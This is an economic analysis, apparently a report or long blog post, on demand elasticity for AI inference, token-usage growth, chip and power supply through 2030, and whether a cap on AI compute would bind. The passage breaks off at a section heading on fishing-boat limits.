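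The price elasticity of demand for light rose sharply between the 1840s and the 1890s, to about 1.7, and fell rapidly in the twentieth century. At 1.7, halving the price more than triples the amount people want. The elasticity probably rose because cheap light made new activities possible, such as working and shopping after dark, and fell because later price cuts mostly affected rooms and streets that were already bright enough.

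Income had an even larger effect on demand for light. When this effect peaked, a 1% rise in income increased demand by about 3.5%. Because higher income raised demand at any given price, someone who looked only at the price and the quantity sold would have greatly overestimated the price elasticity.

Studies of energy efficiency generally find weaker responses. Sorrell (2007) reviewed more than 500 of them in *The Rebound Effect*, a report for the UK Energy Research Centre. For household heating, household cooling and car travel in rich countries, the direct rebound was usually below 30%, equivalent to an elasticity below 0.3. The economy-wide rebound was harder to measure and probably larger, since people spend the money they save on other things that use energy. Sorrell found no good evidence that efficiency routinely raises total energy use, but considered such an increase more likely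 for technologies with many uses, particularly early in their adoption.

AI today looks more like lighting in the nineteenth century than home heating in a rich country, because it has many possible uses and companies are still discovering them. This is a reason to expect a higher long-run elasticity than the energy studies suggest, although we can't estimate the elasticity from this comparison. Lighting was also unusual, and its elasticity was above 1 for only part of its history.

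### A range for all AI use

In the first few months after a price fall, the elasticity of total AI use is probably below 1. The best estimate for individual sellers is only slightly above 1, and it includes customers taken from competitors. Ramp's data also suggest that the elasticity of total use is below 1. How far below is unclear, because no study has separated new use from switching between sellers.

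For a cap that lasts several years, a reasonable range for the price elasticity of demand is about 0.5 to 1.5. This range is a judgment, not a statistical interval. Elasticity would be near the lower end if human review and other costs limit how much more AI people want, and if some uses become saturated. It would be near the upper end if companies reorganize around cheap AI and keep finding new uses for it, as people did when lighting became cheaper. A value near 1 seems somewhat more likely than either extreme, but there is little evidence for that.

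This range includes the break-even elasticity of about 0.73, so we can't tell from it whether efficiency gains would make a cap bind harder. At the growth rates in the three-year example, and with no shift in demand, the amount of compute users want would shrink at the low end of the range and roughly triple every year at the high end.

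## Has AI use outgrown efficiency so far?

AI use grew faster than efficiency through 2025, so total computing for AI rose steeply even as each task needed less. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI computing in the United States grew from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2023 to 3.4 million in 2024 and 10.7 million in 2025, or about 3.1-fold a year.

The spending estimate starts from projections of AI data centers' electricity use, converts them into working hours for each type of chip, and prices those hours at rental rates. Spending rose 2.4-fold a year, but compute grew faster, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before.

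These totals include training, which an inference cap would not count. Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on the split and assumed that inference took half of the compute every year. The conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. Inference compute would still have grown 2.6-fold a year if its share had fallen from 60% to 40% over the two years, and 3.8-fold a year if its share had risen from 40% to 60%.

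The output from all this compute is harder to estimate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that inference output, adjusted for quality, grew 39-fold a year. They multiplied the growth in spending by a 16-fold yearly fall in the price of AI at a fixed level of performance, assuming that profit margins stayed about the same. That would mean output per FLOP rose more than 12-fold a year. If it rose only 3-fold a year, the factor used so far, output would have grown about ninefold.

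### The record in tokens

Companies and governments usually report AI use in tokens. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reports from the same speech that the monthly figure was 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. Growth had slowed from about 50-fold a year to about 7-fold.

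In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz (2025) quotes a Google statement from July 2025 that put the company's monthly total at 980 trillion tokens. By October, it was 1.3 quadrillion. In a later article, Tunguz noted that the total had grown by about 250 trillion each month between May and July, but by only 107 trillion each month between July and October. Growth then recovered, averaging about 270 trillion each month between October and the following May.

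Google also reports how many tokens developers and companies use by connecting their own software to its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the figures for five quarters, which rise from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion. Use grew by roughly 40% to 60% every quarter, with no clear slowdown.

China's national figure for daily token use rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026). TechNode (2025) reported more than 30 trillion for the end of June 2025. In July 2026 a senior official at a state research academy was still citing the March number. TechNode (2026) links the growth to wider use of agents.

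The Chinese figures don't fit together well. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives an annual total that works out to about 58 trillion tokens a day. If use averaged 15 trillion a day in the first half of 2025, it must have averaged about 100 trillion in the second half, but it officially reached that level only at the end of December. The agency that collects the data may have changed its method or coverage.

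Estimates for the whole world differ even more. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* summarizes a report by the research firm Exponential View, which put the total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026. In May, Epoch AI cited a figure from the same firm equivalent to about 13 quadrillion a month. A few months of growth could explain the difference, because use that grows 14-fold a year doubles about every three months. But I/O Fund, an investment research site, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of only 5.6 quadrillion. Google and China together would exceed that, at about 7.5 quadrillion.

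| Tokens processed | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 480 trillion a month (May 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion a month (May 2026) | 6.7-fold |
| Google, outside developers and companies | 7 billion a minute (third quarter of 2025) | 32 billion a minute (third quarter of 2026) | 4.6-fold |
| China | 30 trillion a day (June 2025) | 140 trillion a day (March 2026) | 7.8-fold |
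| World, Exponential View | – | 30 quadrillion a month (mid-2026) | 14-fold |

### What token counts hide

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that this figure mostly reflects computing effort and has little to do with practical value. But token counts are a poor guide to computing effort too, because a token takes far fewer operations on a small model than on a large one. Many of Google's tokens probably come from the AI summaries in its search results, and Google doesn't publish the size of the models that write them.

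Most counts also combine input and output. If Google's models take in eight tokens for every one they produce, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens they process each second are output. Exponential View estimates that total tokens worldwide grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while the output users received grew about 30-fold, because input and hidden reasoning grew faster.

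To account for better models, Exponential View multiplies output tokens by a capability score. The product grew 33-fold to 59-fold, depending on whose score Exponential View used. The range is wide because these scores have no natural unit. A model that scores 150 is not necessarily 50% more useful than one that scores 100.

Because of caching, token counts overstate how much compute agents use. In Exponential View's figures, a programming task takes about 3,390 tokens in a chat and 4.17 million when an agent does it, roughly 1,200 times as many. If 92% of the agent's tokens were cached, as in the best test described earlier, the model would have to process only about 330,000, about 100 times as many as in the chat. Attention would add to the work, but compute would still have grown much less than the token count.

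### Epoch AI's comparison of demand and supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the growth of token use with the growth of the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about 10-fold a year, both at Google and worldwide, although Google's own figures for the year to May show about 7-fold growth. It concluded that demand was probably growing faster than supply and that a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun.

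However, growth in tokens served can't by itself show that demand exceeds supply, because there were enough chips to process every token counted. If tokens grew 10-fold and capacity grew 3.4-fold, then either operators used more of their capacity or the average token took less of it. Dividing 10 by 3.4 gives 2.9, about the same as the yearly gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that smaller and more efficient models allowed token use to grow so quickly.

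Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. It did not know what sizes of model produced the tokens or how much longer requests had become, and prices changed during the period. Its capacity figure also leaves out gains in model efficiency. These gains can increase demand for large models by making them more capable, or reduce it by letting small models replace them.

More recent figures show a smaller gap. Use by Google's outside developers grew 4.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the growth in agentic capacity mentioned earlier from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Exponential View's 14-fold figure still implies a large gap, so the answer depends heavily on whose tokens one counts.

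Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from programmers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

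The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI every day. If that share of engineers matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is a high estimate because it assumes that everyone spends the full $300 on the cheaper model. At Claude's prices, the same budgets would buy about 800 million tokens a second.

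The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could have met all of this demand if requests were as long as it assumed. With 25,000 input tokens per request, they could produce 6 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens, they could produce only 500 million a second, which might not be enough. Epoch AI counted only two types of Nvidia chip, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it also assumed that all of them were used for inference. Programmers could plausibly use up the world's capacity by giving agents very long jobs, but the calculation doesn't show that they had done so.

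### Lower prices or stronger demand?

Many commentators attribute the growth in use to lower prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this growth "Jevons paradox in action". Slok cited the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index, the source of the earlier figure that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. He thinks companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents, automating more work and generating more code.

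A spending index can't distinguish the effect of lower prices from a shift in demand. The consulting firm Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while use grew 5.5-fold. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the top of the range suggested earlier, halving the price would raise use only 2.8-fold, so demand at an unchanged price must also have roughly doubled. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would have nearly quadrupled. Bain attributes the growth to both causes: companies upgraded to better models, agents used more tokens per request, and teams gave AI more work once they believed it could do it.

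The Business Engineer reports that every 10% price cut brings 12% to 18% more tokens, an elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8. It illustrates this with the 50-fold rise in Google's monthly tokens alongside a 97% fall in price. Those two numbers imply an elasticity of 1.1, but only if lower prices caused all of the growth. People who see an AI summary above their search results pay nothing for it and may not have requested it. Google decided to add the summaries, probably in part because tokens had become cheap, so some of the growth reflects Google's response to cost rather than its users'.

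Other changes would have raised demand even at constant prices. Rijo reports that the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026. On OpenRouter, the share of prompts that lead a model to use a tool, a rough measure of agentic work, rose from about 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic is perhaps the clearest case of a demand shift. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the company had planned to grow about 10-fold in 2026 but then grew at a rate that could make it 80 times as big. Anthropic sets its own prices and could plan for their effects, so lower prices can't easily explain the surprise. Parekh attributes the growth to the popularity of its coding and workplace agents.

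### Signs of scarcity

Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $3.05 an hour when the chip was new and $1.70 in mid-2025, when investors feared that companies had built too many data centers. By mid-2026 the price had risen to $2.40, according to The Business Engineer. Older chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so a 41% increase is a strong sign that compute was scarce. The increase doesn't give the exact scarcity price, since $1.70 may have been less than the full cost of owning and running the chip.

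In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive told investors that "we continue to be supply constrained". He presented this as a sign of success, and companies like to tell investors that demand is strong. But Google's cloud business also had $514 billion in unfulfilled contracts.

Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. This suggests that capacity was short for only part of the day. A capacity cap would make such a shortage worse, but an operations cap might not restrict use at all if the daily total stayed low enough.

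From October 9, 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app. Google gave no reason, and it may simply want more people to pay. But the change fits Epoch AI's prediction in May that a compute shortage would move ordinary users to smaller models and leave the largest ones for customers who pay more.

AI developers are also spending much more on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about 4-fold a year, and OpenAI's about 3-fold. These figures include training, and some of the recent growth comes from higher rental prices for compute.

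Revenue has grown even faster. Epoch AI (2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, or about 7.5-fold a year. So they were earning more revenue per dollar spent on compute. Scarcity may have allowed them to charge more, but they may also have used their chips more efficiently or moved some of them from training to serving customers.

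### Signs of restraint

Some large customers have started to limit their spending. Companies such as Meta and Amazon had encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Rogelberg says the period of unrestricted use may be over, and the August fall in spending per employee among Ramp's heaviest users is consistent with this.

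Uber's limit still allows a lot of spending. The Business Engineer notes that it would put Uber in the top 10% of businesses Ramp tracks, and that if 5,000 engineers all reached it, the company would spend about $90 million a year, roughly 1% of its operating profit before depreciation.

A budget also limits dollars rather than operations. An engineer who always spends the full $1,500 will buy twice as many tokens if the price halves, so the elasticity is exactly 1. In the model of a cap, more output per FLOP then leaves wanted compute unchanged, while cheaper hardware increases it. If every customer had a fixed budget and always spent it, wanted compute would still grow by 30% to 50% a year at the rates of hardware improvement used so far. Budgets would slow demand growth considerably, but they would not stop a fixed cap from binding.

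Switching to cheaper models can reduce the compute needed for a given amount of work. Among OpenRouter customers who choose a model for each request, the combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% of tokens in a year, as cheaper models from Chinese companies gained share. These customers are unusually willing to switch and make up a small part of the market. In late 2025 OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, according to *State of AI*, while Google processed more than 40 trillion.

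Small models probably matter more when companies use them for ordinary tasks on a huge scale. In the second quarter of 2026, Google cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to the lowest level since launch while adding more advanced features. Pichai credited improvements in engineering and hardware. If most people are satisfied with answers like these, their demand for compute could level off or fall. So far, though, growth in agentic work has more than offset any such savings.

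### A chip shortage and a legal cap

Companies could respond to the shortage of 2026 by buying more chips. When the rent on an H100 rises well above its cost, investors finance new data centers, and the added supply eventually brings the rent down. Under a binding cap, a high price would not increase the permitted compute, so the price would stay high until output per FLOP caught up with demand, demand fell, or governments raised the cap.

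The American estimates give a sense of how large the difference could be. Suppose the United States had frozen AI compute at its 2024 level. In 2025 users would have had only 32% of the compute that they actually used. If 2025 prices just covered costs, and inference grew as fast as the total, the model gives the following scarcity prices:

| Elasticity | Scarcity price in 2025, relative to the cost of an operation |
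|---|---|
| 1.5 | 114% |
| 1 | 214% |
| 0.5 | 885% |

All three are much larger than the 41% rise in the rent of an H100. The scarcity price is highest when the elasticity is low, because people then give up two-thirds of their use only if the price rises enormously. A low elasticity helps keep demand below the cap when efficiency improves, but it makes the cap much more costly to users once demand has outgrown it.

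The calculation probably overstates what would have happened, since it assumes people would have wanted just as much AI under a cap. Developers improved their models partly by using more compute, and companies built agents into their products because they expected to be able to run them cheaply. With compute frozen at the 2024 level, fewer of those models and products would have existed, and demand would have grown more slowly. Data from 2025 and 2026 can't show how much more slowly, because the supply of chips kept growing.

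## How much inference compute might the world want by 2030?

If recent trends continue, the world will have about 39 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. But that would probably take more than $8 trillion of spending in 2030 alone, so 6 to 30 times as much seems more likely. Demand for computing power is harder to predict than how much companies can build.

A supply projection adds up the chips, memory, electricity and money that companies are likely to have. A demand projection starts from the number of users, the tasks they give to AI and the compute each task takes. The two can differ widely. Similarly, airlines' orders for new planes show how many people could fly in 2030, but not how many will want to at a fare that covers the cost. Some planes will fly half empty if airlines order too many, and fares will rise if they order too few.

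Whether an inference cap binds depends on demand, but supply is easier to measure and limits what people can use. Supply also reflects demand indirectly, because investors pay for data centers they expect customers to fill.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the conversion uses each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

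Not all of these chips were running, because data centers need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The total for the end of 2026 is probably about 50 million H100-equivalents. The stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have added about 13 million that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total would reach 53 million. The 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity mentioned earlier would bring it to 52 million. Fifty million H100s have a peak speed of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is 500 times Aguirre's proposed limit for a single system.

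The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts all the chips sold, including any that owners have since retired. This makes little difference so far, because all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data.

### How fast the stock is growing

The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes an exceptional surge after the release of ChatGPT. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between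 generations of chips.

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at nearly the same rate. From 20 million at the end of 2025, it would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 with sales of 33 million, then 2.6-fold in 2027 with sales of 83 million.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected growth of 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's May 2026 study of inference capacity extended a trend of 3.4-fold a year to 2032. Over four years, the first rate would multiply the stock of compute by 28 and the second by 134.

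### Money and electricity

We can test these growth rates by asking what they would cost. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, and the stock grows by a factor of *g*, then

spending in 2030 = $1 trillion × (g / 1.3)^4

Electricity use depends on how much power each H100-equivalent needs. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. *AI in 2030* projects that computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and AI's electricity use 1.6-fold, so computing capacity per watt would improve about 1.44-fold a year. At that rate, an H100-equivalent would need about 0.18 kilowatts by 2030.

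| Yearly growth | Stock in 2030, relative to 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2030 | Spending in 2030 | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 times | 800 million | $6 trillion | 150 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 39 times | 2 billion | $14 trillion | 360 GW |
| 3.3-fold | 119 times | 6 billion | $42 trillion | 1,080 GW |

The world currently uses about 3,500 GW of electricity on average. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would require nearly a third of that supply and more than a third of today's world economic output by 2030. Neither seems possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would still cost about $14 trillion, or 12% of today's output. That would fall to about $8 trillion if a dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing power each year.

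The power estimates could easily be 40% too high or too low. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 GW, which could be as little as 0.7 kilowatts each. But OpenAI's computing power per watt rose only about 34% in 2025, and if efficiency improved at that rate through 2030, the world would need about 40% more electricity that year than the table shows.

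The stock would still grow substantially if spending grew more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and that this investment already takes up most of their operating profits. If worldwide AI spending grew at that rate through 2030, the stock would grow about 26-fold. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, the stock would grow about 6-fold, because companies would keep adding chips and each dollar would buy more computing power.

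### Memory, factories and lead times

When factories are full, buyers can't immediately get more chips by spending more. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips.

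AI chip designers could take a larger share of logic production from makers of phones and computers, but little memory or packaging is left. Even if AI chips used all the remaining memory and packaging, the supply of AI chips would rise by no more than about 11%. Further growth has to come from new factories or from getting more computing power from the same amount of memory.

Memory is already scarce, and Downing (2026) warns in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that the shortage could worsen as people use more agents, which need large caches. Big technology companies have been trying to secure supplies in advance. By August, they had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, according to Shilov (2026) in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*.

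Epoch AI has estimated how long each kind of expansion takes:

- A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months.
- An ordinary data center takes one to two years, and a very large one or a new power plant takes two to three.
- Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.
- Building an advanced chip factory from scratch takes four to five years.

A factory whose planning starts at the end of 2026 would produce few chips before 2031. Most chips sold in 2030 will have to come from factories that already exist or that companies have already begun to plan, so a sudden acceleration in chip production is unlikely. A sudden fall is easier to imagine because, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, a single company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips.

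Output can still jump within a few months when a better chip enters production. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, with only about 65% more chips, because the chips were more powerful. Its third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the computing power that the five designers had sold by the end of 2025.

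### How much compute goes to inference

There is no good measurement of how the world divides its compute between training and inference. The report cited earlier puts inference at four times training, which implies that inference makes up 80% of the two combined. *AI in 2030* forecasts that a model will use about as much compute for inference over its lifetime as its developer used to train it. Inference would then be half of a released model's total compute, but less than half of a developer's, because developers also run experiments and train models they never release.

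Even a precise estimate for developers such as OpenAI would leave out most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI divisions of Google and Meta together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Google rents many of its chips to customers, and both Google and Meta use a lot of compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads to show each user. Running a recommender system is also inference, so anyone setting a cap would have to decide whether to count it.

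The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. During reinforcement learning, a model generates millions of attempted solutions. The chips do the same work as when they serve a customer, but the purpose is training. If a cap counted this work as inference, inference's share of compute would be higher, perhaps much higher.

Half is a reasonable starting point for inference's share of compute, with 20% and 80% as low and high cases for 2030. The table shows how much inference compute would grow from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 if that share started at 50%.

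| Yearly growth in the stock | Share falls to 20% | Share stays at 50% | Share rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 times | 16 times | 26 times |
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | 39 times | 62 times |
| 3.3-fold | 47 times | 119 times | 190 times |

The growth rate of total compute matters more than the share used for inference. Raising that share from 50% to 80% adds only 60% to inference compute, and even raising it to 100% would only double it. These figures count only FLOP/s, so useful output could grow faster if memory and connections between chips keep improving.

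The leading AI companies' compute could grow faster than the world total for a while as they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, and after that their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total.

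### Hundreds of millions of agents

One way to picture the planned supply is by the number of AI agents it could run at once. In a report for Epoch AI, Jason Li projected how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

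Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the result at 30 million to 170 million agents using the best models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones. An agent that runs all week works about as many hours as four full-time employees, so the best models would supply as many working hours as roughly 140 million to 720 million people. For comparison, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye point out that this compares only hours. Agents can work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies.

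The chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 million to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same number of agents could therefore take 32 to 63 times as much compute on Claude Fable 5 as on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If users moved from expensive models to cheap ones, the compute saved could support most or all of the growth in agent numbers that would otherwise require a 39-fold increase in supply.

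If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year after 2027, it would be almost 16 times as large by the end of 2030. It could then run about 470 million to 2.7 billion agents on today's best models. At the high end, they would work as many hours as 11 billion full-time employees, which is more than the human population. More efficient models would raise these numbers.

### Is there enough work for them?

Nobody knows whether customers will want so many agents. Li and Bye estimate that AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year from the planned supply if only 20% of all compute served paying customers and prices stayed at their current level. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

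Some combination of lower prices, idle chips and other uses of compute would have to close this gap. If 20% of compute still served paying customers, revenue of $1 trillion would require average prices 62% to 81% below today's. A drop that large is quite possible. Duane McMullen commented on the article that prices have been falling by about half every quarter. At the 47% quarterly decline that Roodman estimated, a service that earns $5.3 trillion at October 2026 prices would earn about $220 billion at end-of-2027 prices. Customers might pay more for better agents, but the chips alone don't guarantee any particular revenue. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to avoid a glut.

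AI companies might use many of the agents themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each would work at 50 times the speed of human thought, or about 500 words a second. The copies would do AI research, running mostly on specialized inference chips and using only 6% of the company's compute.

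Together they would produce 500 million words a second, nearly four times the earlier estimate for all of Google's products. This forecast depends on the scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities and the efficiency of future models, so it is much more speculative than an estimate of chip production. But it shows that demand for inference could grow enormously even without more customers. There are already signs of such growth inside AI companies. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month, a pace that can't last for years.

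The head of Futurum, a technology research firm, makes a more modest forecast. Downing reports that agents now use about five times as many tokens as people do and that he expects the ratio to reach ten. If people's own use stayed the same, total use would rise from six times that amount to eleven times, an increase of 83%. Compute would probably rise even less, since agents mostly reread text that operators can keep in a cache. A 16-fold or 39-fold increase would also require people to use much more AI directly, or the ratio to rise far above ten.

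The most sceptical forecast is about investment rather than demand. In the pseudonymous essay *The Cost of Abundance*, Hunchfox (2026) predicts $3.8 trillion of AI investment from 2023 through 2030, give or take half a trillion. Hunchfox expects AI to become routine in most industries but thinks that investment will outrun revenue, that most of the investment will be unprofitable, and that a credit crunch will follow.

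This forecast would require spending to fall sharply. If investment grew 70% a year to reach $1 trillion in 2026, companies would have spent about $2.1 trillion from 2023 through 2026. That leaves $1.7 trillion for 2027 through 2030, or a little over $400 billion a year. The stock would then grow only about 3-fold by the end of 2030. Shilov describes nearly $2 trillion of commitments, which make such a low total less likely, although companies might be able to delay or cancel some.

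A crash could happen even while AI use kept rising, because competition could push prices down and lose investors money. Hunchfox expects this, with some data centers selling for well below their construction cost while AI continues to run. Cheap surplus chips would encourage more use.

### Projecting demand from prices

The economic model described earlier can turn assumptions about demand into a rough projection. At the growth rates in the three-year example, wanted compute changes each year by a factor of

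s × 4.47^ε / 3

where ε is the price elasticity and *s* is the factor by which demand shifts each year. The table shows wanted compute at the end of 2030, relative to the end of 2026.

| Elasticity | No demand shift | Demand shift of 50% a year | Demand doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 25 times | 79 times |
| 1.5 | 98 times | 500 times | 1,600 times |

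The table's range is too wide to be a forecast. Its highest numbers are also unrealistic, because customers' budgets and the time it takes to reorganize work would limit demand long before it grew 1,600-fold. The table does show which assumptions would make demand keep up with supply. At an elasticity of 1, people would want 39 times as much compute if demand shifted up by about 68% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand would have to shift up about 3.5-fold a year to reach the same level.

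Recent shifts in demand have been about that large. Bain's figures for 2025 imply that demand shifted 2.75-fold if elasticity is 1, and nearly 4-fold if it is 0.5. If demand kept shifting that fast, it would outgrow even a 39-fold increase in supply. But part of the 2025 shift came from people and companies starting to use AI seriously, which each of them can do only once. After that, demand can keep shifting quickly only if models keep becoming useful for new kinds of work.

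The table also assumes that people could get all the compute they wanted in 2026. The signs of scarcity described earlier suggest they couldn't, and on November 18 *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as ahead of supply. Some of the growth in supply over the next few years will therefore go to customers who already want more.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. *AI in 2030* expected computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, but it tripled in 2025 and then grew about 2.6-fold. The report also expected leading AI companies' revenue to keep growing threefold a year, but Li and Bye estimate that it has recently grown about fivefold a year.

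The report's electricity forecast looks even more out of date. *AI in 2030* calculated that if AI's electricity use grew 1.6-fold a year, AI data centers would make up 1.2% of the world's electricity demand in 2030, or about 48 GW if the world used 4,000 GW. At the power use per chip assumed above, 50 million H100-equivalents would need about 39 GW at the end of 2026, so AI would probably pass 48 GW in 2027.

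Better models create new demand, and forecasts of what AI can do have also been too cautious. *AI in 2030* cited proving a substantive new theorem without help as an example of a task on which AI had improved little. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Epoch AI also predicted that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of compute. It estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute would add about a year to the time needed for the next expansion. OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have given it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected delays to push this back to about 2035. Instead, OpenAI's growth sped up, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025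 spending. Despite the long lead times, companies seem to have started building early enough to avoid a slowdown so far.

At least one forecast was slightly too high. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected global compute to roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025, but the later estimate was 2.6-fold growth. Even small errors in a growth rate become large over several years. If the annual growth factor is 30% higher than a forecast assumes, the stock after four years will be almost three times as large as predicted.

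## How do producers adapt when an input is capped?

The calculations so far assume that output per FLOP grows about threefold a year with or without a cap. But a cap would make permitted operations more expensive, which could change what researchers work on. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an effect now called induced innovation.

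Suppose an AI company uses 100 units of compute at $1 each. A technique that needs 10% less compute would save it $10, so spending $15 on research to develop it wouldn't be worthwhile. If a cap raised the price to $2, including the permit, and the company still used 100 units, the technique would save $20 and the research would be worthwhile. But a binding cap reduces the total compute that companies use. If this company used only 50 units, the technique would again save $10, less than the research costs.

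The incentive to save operations therefore depends on whether the cap raises or lowers total spending on compute and permits. In the earlier example of a freeze on American AI compute at its 2024 level, spending in 2025 would have been about three times as high as without the freeze if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, the same if it were 1, and about a third lower if it were 1.5. So a cap strengthens the incentive only if the elasticity is below 1.

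A cap also encourages companies to use more of the inputs it doesn't cover. An inference cap doesn't cover training, so a developer could train a small model for much longer, until it could do the work of a larger one with fewer operations per answer. Fishers have long made this kind of substitution.

### Limits on fishing boats

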